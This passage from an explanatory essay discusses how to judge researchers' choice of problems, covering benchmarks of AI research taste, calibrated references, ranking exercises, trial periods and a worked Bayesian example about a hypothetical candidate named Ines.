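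In a follow-up published in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models and compared its methods with proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 percent. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its runs on this problem and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have done much better than the human average. Evidently, even experienced researchers can get very uneven results when each has a single attempt.

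In Anthropic's test of next steps, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual step at 64 percent of the 129 moments when the researcher had made a mistake, but preferred models' suggestions at only about 20 percent of the moments when the researcher had chosen well. Even a mediocre suggestion will often beat a step already known to be wrong. An equal mix of these moments would give about 42 percent, so the result depends heavily on which moments the experimenter picks. A reference letter that describes only a researcher's best or worst decisions has the same selection problem.

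### What benchmarks count as good taste

Many tests of research judgment use a substitute for an idea's eventual value, which avoids the expense of carrying out the idea. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that different substitutes measure different things. Baig and colleagues treat a confident expert's preference as the right answer. Other benchmarks use the next step a paper's authors recommended, the direction that turned out better, or the papers the field went on to publish.

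*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models a paper's goal and results and asked which of two directions to pursue next. One direction was recommended in that paper, and the other came from a similar paper. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two directions that AI agents took from the same point in a task, and the right answer was the one that led to the better outcome. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and measured how closely the proposals matched papers published in 2026.

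| Benchmark | What counts as good taste | Score from guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Choosing the proposal a confident safety researcher preferred | 50% | 60% |
| Trehan and Chopra | Choosing the authors' own next step | 25% | 67.5% |
| Pan and colleagues | Choosing the direction that turned out better | 25% | 59.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Proposing ideas like those the field published next | Not applicable | Under half the human level |

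The two scores of about 60 percent are not comparable. Pan and colleagues ask every question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. Trehan and Chopra use the same rule. A model guessing at random would be right both times on about a quarter of the questions.

Matching the authors' next step is a doubtful measure of quality, because authors may recommend whatever is convenient for their own group. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as objectively correct. When ten people tried some of the questions, seeing each in only one order, they picked the authors' direction in 61 percent of their 95 answers. Chance in that version was 50 percent, so a researcher who preferred the other direction would have agreed with many of those answers.

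The field's later choices are an imperfect standard too. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the models' ideas on average matched those in the 2026 papers at only 18 percent of the level at which the papers matched one another. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched best, but expert reviewers who read a sample of the proposals gave that model the lowest ratings. If the field is drifting towards easy problems, as Wentworth argues, proposals to work on those problems will also score higher on this measure.

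Reviewers gave the lowest ratings for expected success to the proposals that resembled no published paper. These averaged 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper and 71 for the human papers. Reviewers correctly identified 86 percent of the proposals as coming from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. The human papers also had an advantage because ideas that fail early seldom become papers. Several of the six models were small and inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

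Using actual outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion but makes the choices very hard to judge in advance. In Pan and colleagues' test, models answered 62 percent of the questions correctly on average when the deciding fact was already visible. When the answer depended on substantial later work, as it does for most research problems, they got 21 percent, slightly below guessing.

Of these four benchmarks, only Zhong and colleagues' lets the model choose its own problem. In the other three, someone else has already narrowed the choice to two options. A model could score high on those three without being able to come up with good options itself, just as a student could pick well from a mentor's list without being able to write one.

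### Judging a person's ideas on paper

Readers should estimate separately how likely an idea is to work and how much it would be worth if it did. Suppose one idea would be worth 8 units and has a 20 percent chance of working, while another would be worth 5 and has a 60 percent chance. The first is more exciting, but its expected worth is 1.6 units, against 3 for the second. Reviewers who assume success, as many did before the projects in Si and colleagues' experiment began, will wrongly pick the first. It also helps to ask which parts of the plan the researcher would cut if time ran short, and whether the idea would still be worth testing without them.

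Readers' disagreement also weakens the case for judging choices by what the researcher knew at the time. The estimate that this could cut the number of self-chosen projects needed from 16 to four assumes that the evaluator judges every choice without error. If one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the total noise per project rises from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, and the evaluator needs 20 projects, more than the 16 needed when judging by results. Averaging four independent judges reduces the noise to about 0.71 and the number of projects to eight. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed so seldom before discussion that their individual errors may well have had a standard deviation above 1.

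The judges should record their scores before they learn how the project turned out, because a decision that looks obviously wrong in hindsight may have been a reasonable bet. In Pan and colleagues' study, two human reviewers judged after seeing the outcomes, and 170 of their 172 clear verdicts matched the benchmark's answers. The same kind of choice was difficult for the strongest models, which had not seen the outcomes.

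If judges discuss the proposals, they should first score them alone and say how confident they are. They can then use the discussion to find misreadings and missing background, and give more weight to the judgments people are still sure of afterwards. If they still disagree about how future AI will behave, their individual scores and reasons are more useful than an average, which would hide, for example, that two judges thought an idea excellent and two thought it pointless.

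A written proposal is also weaker evidence about its author now that AI can help write it. Even the 2024 model in Si and colleagues' experiment produced proposals that reviewers rated above those of human experts. An applicant with a newer model can submit an impressive idea without having chosen it, so it helps to ask which other ideas they rejected and what result would make them drop this one. AI also can't yet judge such proposals reliably. In Baig and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave them by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone screening applications with a model should at least run each comparison in both orders.

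## References, trials and exercises when the record is not enough

Most early-career records contain few self-chosen projects, and a good proposal may owe a lot to a mentor or an AI model. An evaluator who needs more evidence can question people who have worked with the candidate, or watch the candidate work. Both take time, so it helps to first work out how serious a mistake would be in the role.

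### Which mistake costs more

For a job running planned experiments, the expensive mistake is to hire someone with fine ideas who can't finish things. For a grant to work alone, it is to back someone who finishes everything and chooses badly. Suppose a good chooser would produce *G* more than the next-best use of the money, and an ordinary one would produce *L* less. The appointment is then worth making if the probability that the candidate is a good chooser is above

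*L* / (*L* + *G*)

The threshold is 50 percent if the loss and the gain are equal, and 75 percent if the loss is three times as large.

Different employers need different skills. Rohin Shah, whose career FAQ distinguishes research leads from contributors, heads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours, he said that the team knows what it needs to do and that the harder part is implementing it. A change meant to make Gemini safer can have unexpected effects on perhaps a hundred other requirements, such as speed and the number of languages it handles. Shah says the team increasingly needs people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", rather than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He still values research taste,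 though mostly the tactical kind, because implementers have to build good evaluations of their own systems.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, including people who set new agendas, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shah was describing what one team needed at the time, and MATS's interviewees also strongly preferred Iterators at the time. The interviewees' forecast may be wrong. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up. Still, an employer who expects to keep someone for five years has more reason to look for good problem choice than one filling a post for a year.

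### What a referee can add

MATS's interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. They considered this much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. A hiring mistake hurts their organisations, which have too few senior people to supervise someone who needs a lot of help. They gave little weight to ordinary academic reference letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

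A calibrated reference lets the reader compare a rating with the referee's other assessments. If a referee gives a candidate 4.8 out of 5 but gives students 4.6 on average, the candidate is only 0.2 above that average. A 4.2 from a referee who averages 3.2 is a full point above average and is probably the stronger endorsement.

Some evidence for this comes from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,320 applications to a leading doctoral programme. Referees who wrote for several applicants were less inclined to give everyone the top rating, and their ratings were more closely tied to applicants' test scores. An applicant's rating relative to the referee's average helped predict admission to a top-ten programme, even after accounting for the rating itself. Among applicants who went on to doctoral programmes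 of similar rank, those with better ratings and letters were more likely to become assistant professors at top-ten departments.

Test scores are a poor measure of research judgment. Frequent referees were also more prominent economists, so their names may have impressed committees. The rating form covered academic performance, intellectual potential, research potential and writing, but not problem choice.

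A well-connected referee may not be well calibrated. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that, for summer 2026, mentors shortlisted 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the previous group of fellows, those with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Knowing where the referee worked didn't improve on predictions from reviewers' scores alone. The sample was only 86 fellows, and the analysis didn't consider what the referees wrote.

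MATS's interviewees also suggested that fellows leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. This would make mentors easier to compare, but it might not separate the skills, because MATS's mentors tend to rate a fellow similarly on everything. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, even ratings of commitment to the mission rose and fell with ratings of research execution.

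### Questions about events

It is harder to give a blanket answer to a question about what happened than to a request for a score. These questions can help a referee distinguish the two skills:

| Question for the referee | An answer that suggests good problem choice | An answer that suggests good execution |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the project? | The candidate, before I had thought of it | I did, and the candidate worked out the design |
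| Which alternatives did the candidate reject, and why? | Two plausible ones, for reasons I found convincing | None, but the candidate chose the methods well |
| What happened when you were too busy to supervise? | The candidate noticed that the question was weak and found a better one | The planned experiments all got done |
| What did you correct most often? | Details of the code and design | The direction |

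The question about light supervision matters because, as MATS's interviewees noted, three months is often too short to show how independent someone is. A mentor who meets a fellow three times a week may not know either. To find out, mentors can plan to stop suggesting next steps for the last three weeks and write down what the fellow does.

Another good question is how many people the referee has supervised, and how many of them the referee would trust to choose their own problems for a year. "Three out of twenty, and she is one of them" is more useful than "outstanding". Referees can still mislead, because some want to help a student they like, and a mentor who supplies every idea may never have noticed whether the student had ideas of their own.

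The evaluator can start by asking the candidate which projects they dropped and why, then what first made them doubt each project, how long they continued after that, and who disagreed. A candidate who made the decision themselves can usually describe a particular result or conversation that prompted it. A candidate who has dropped nothing may have had no authority to do so, so the evaluator can ask what they would have dropped if they could.

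The evaluator should ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers before discussing them with colleagues. In a review of research on hiring for all kinds of jobs, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that structured interviews were on average the best predictor of job performance. Work samples were also among the better predictors, though much weaker than earlier reviews had suggested. Results varied a lot between settings, and few of the jobs are likely to have involved choosing research problems.

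### An exercise in ranking proposals

A team can also test judgment by having every candidate rank the same six proposals. These could be the team's own past projects, provided outsiders don't know how they turned out. For each proposal, the candidate estimates how likely it is to work and how valuable it would be if it did, and says what pilot result would be a reason to stop. It helps to include one proposal with an excellent plan for a question that hardly matters, and another with a clumsy but easily repaired plan for an important question. Someone who thinks mainly about execution may prefer the first.

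Experts often disagree about proposals, so a candidate who disagrees with the evaluator isn't necessarily wrong. The evaluator should give most weight to the candidate's reasons and less to how the projects turned out. A candidate who ranks six proposals at random has a one in three chance of putting the most valuable project in the top two. Suppose good choosers do so two times in three and everyone else does no better than chance. Success in one exercise then doubles the odds that the candidate is a good chooser, which is useful evidence but not conclusive.

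MATS gave some of its summer 2026 applicants a research taste test in which they evaluated a research direction in a fictional scenario. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took it. Mentors shortlisted 47 percent of those who exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those who fell below them. But mentors may have seen the results before shortlisting, and no ratings of these applicants' later research were available yet, so the analysis can't show whether the test identifies good researchers.

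The test seems to measure something consistently. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the test's two parts, while neither part had much relation to the score for the rest of the application. The test may mainly measure tactical taste. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a similar test for the following group, on which the applicant spent about 90 minutes, mostly forming hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to do first.

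Coaching can distort any exercise of this kind. In the summer 2026 test, the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as those who exceeded expectations, who averaged 64.4. Applicants can also tailor their preparation to the assessor. The same applicant sensibly recommends writing about topics that other applicants won't choose and avoiding follow-ups that a paper itself suggests, but an evaluator reading the essay can't tell whether a writer chose the topic because it matters or because it would stand out. The applicant also spent about ten hours preparing for a 25-minute interview on research taste, including time working out what the interviewer wanted to see.

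Shared opinions are harder to detect because nobody is trying to mislead. A candidate who reads the same forums as the judges will know which projects people there admire, and may rank the proposals "correctly" without much thought. To check, the evaluator can change a fact in the conversation afterwards, for example by asking whether the candidate's favourite project would still be worth doing if another group had just published the result it was meant to produce. A candidate who understood the original reasons for the project should be able to say which still hold.

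A short time limit favours people who already know the topic. Choosing a real problem usually takes weeks of reading and a pilot, which nobody can fit into 90 minutes. But a longer written exercise may not work better. MATS also grades research plans that fellows write during the programme. These grades have correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, and the correlation has weakened over successive groups.

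### A trial with a free choice of problem

A trial gives the evaluator more evidence, but only if the candidate has a real choice of problem. In an ordinary fellowship, the fellow and mentor often negotiate the problem. MATS's *Summer 2026* page, for example, says that fellows develop their research directions with their mentors.

Some of MATS's interviewees wanted to observe people for longer than three months before hiring them. Others suggested four-week trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Four weeks should be enough to see how well someone executes an assigned task. Whether a problem was worth choosing rarely becomes clear that quickly, so a short trial has to focus on how the candidate chose it.

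In the first week of such a trial, the candidate could do background reading and write down at least three possible research questions, with reasons for and against each. The host would answer factual questions but not suggest or veto anything. The candidate would then run a pilot and decide in writing, at the end of the second week, whether to continue, change the question or stop. Two people who don't know how the pilot went would score the reasons from the first week. The last two weeks would show how well the candidate executes, although giving everyone the same short task would make candidates easier to compare.

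Neel Nanda's selection process for MATS has some of these features. For one recent round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. For summer 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 applicants would take part in a five-week online phase, and some would then continue to the full programme. The process lets him see each applicant's choice of problem before he supervises anyone closely. But he also publishes a list of problems he finds interesting, so some applicants will have picked from it. In the earlier round, the online phase ended with a project in pairs, which makes it harder to tell who chose what.

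The same distortions affect trials:

- **Short time.** Candidates will sensibly choose something that gives a result within four weeks, which favours easy problems. The host can also ask what they would work on if they had a year.
- **Coaching.** A former mentor or an AI model may have supplied the question. Notes from the first week, including the rejected ideas, make this easier to detect.
- **Shared opinions.** A candidate who wants the job has a reason to choose the host's favourite topic. At least one of the people scoring the reasons should come from outside the team.

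Trials also exclude good candidates who can't leave a job for a month. For people already in a fellowship, an extension may be better than a trial. MATS offers some fellows another six months or more, which is long enough for the mentor to gradually stop choosing their problems for them.

### One candidate and three roles

Ines is a hypothetical candidate with five good papers. Her mentor assigned the problems for four of them and negotiated the fifth with her. Her code is reliable and her controls are sound, so she executes well. Suppose one in five people with records like hers chooses problems well, which puts the odds that Ines does at 1 to 4.

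Ines's mentor, who has supervised 15 people, says she stopped a weak project while he was on leave and replaced it with a better question. He has seen only one other student do this. The evaluator thinks a mentor is three times as likely to give such an account of someone who chooses problems well as of anyone else. Multiplying the odds that Ines chooses well by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent.

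Ines then does the ranking exercise and puts the most valuable project in her top two, which a good chooser is twice as likely to do as a poor one. The person who scores it hasn't read the mentor's reference, so the two pieces of evidence are reasonably independent. The odds that she is a good chooser become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent.

The file also contains a glowing letter from the director of Ines's fellowship programme. When the evaluator asks, the director says that he never worked with her and based the letter on her mentor's evaluation. The letter adds no evidence, so the probability is still 60 percent. If the evaluator had treated it as another independent account and multiplied by three again, the odds would have risen to 18 to 4, or 82 percent. If the evaluator had also counted an account from a future colleague who had heard the story from the mentor, the result would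 have been 93 percent, still based on one person's account and one exercise.

It is easy to mistake overlapping reports for independent ones. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from four messages. In one task, four computers produced the independent signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw the first signal, 12, and then the average of 12 with each of the others, so their messages were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the messages had been produced and could have worked out the original signals, but many averaged the messages, which gives 9.88 because it counts the 12 too often. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages, and most people avoided it when they saw the independent and overlapping versions side by side. An evaluator can make overlap easier to see by noting next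 to each piece of praise who saw the work first-hand.

The 60 percent is still a rough figure, because the evaluator estimated how much each piece of evidence should count. If the mentor's account only doubles the odds and the exercise multiplies them by 1.5, the result is 43 percent. If they multiply the odds by four and three, it is 75 percent. The decision also depends on the role:

| Role | Cost of a poor chooser | Probability needed | Decision at 60 percent |
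|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who runs planned experiments | Small, since others choose | No minimum | Hire her if she executes better than the other candidates |
| Junior lead whose choices a senior colleague reviews | Equal to the gain from a good one | 50 percent | Appoint her, but check again if the lower estimate seems plausible |
| Independent researcher with a two-year grant | Three times the gain from a good one | 75 percent | Don't award the full grant yet |

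If the funder had counted the director's letter as new evidence, Ines would have seemed to pass the 75 percent threshold and received the two-year grant. With the correct figure, the funder could pay for six months of work on a problem she chooses herself. If her reasons and her decisions along the way are twice as likely to come from a good chooser as from a poor one, the odds rise to 12 to 4, or 75 percent, just enough to make the longer grant a reasonable bet.
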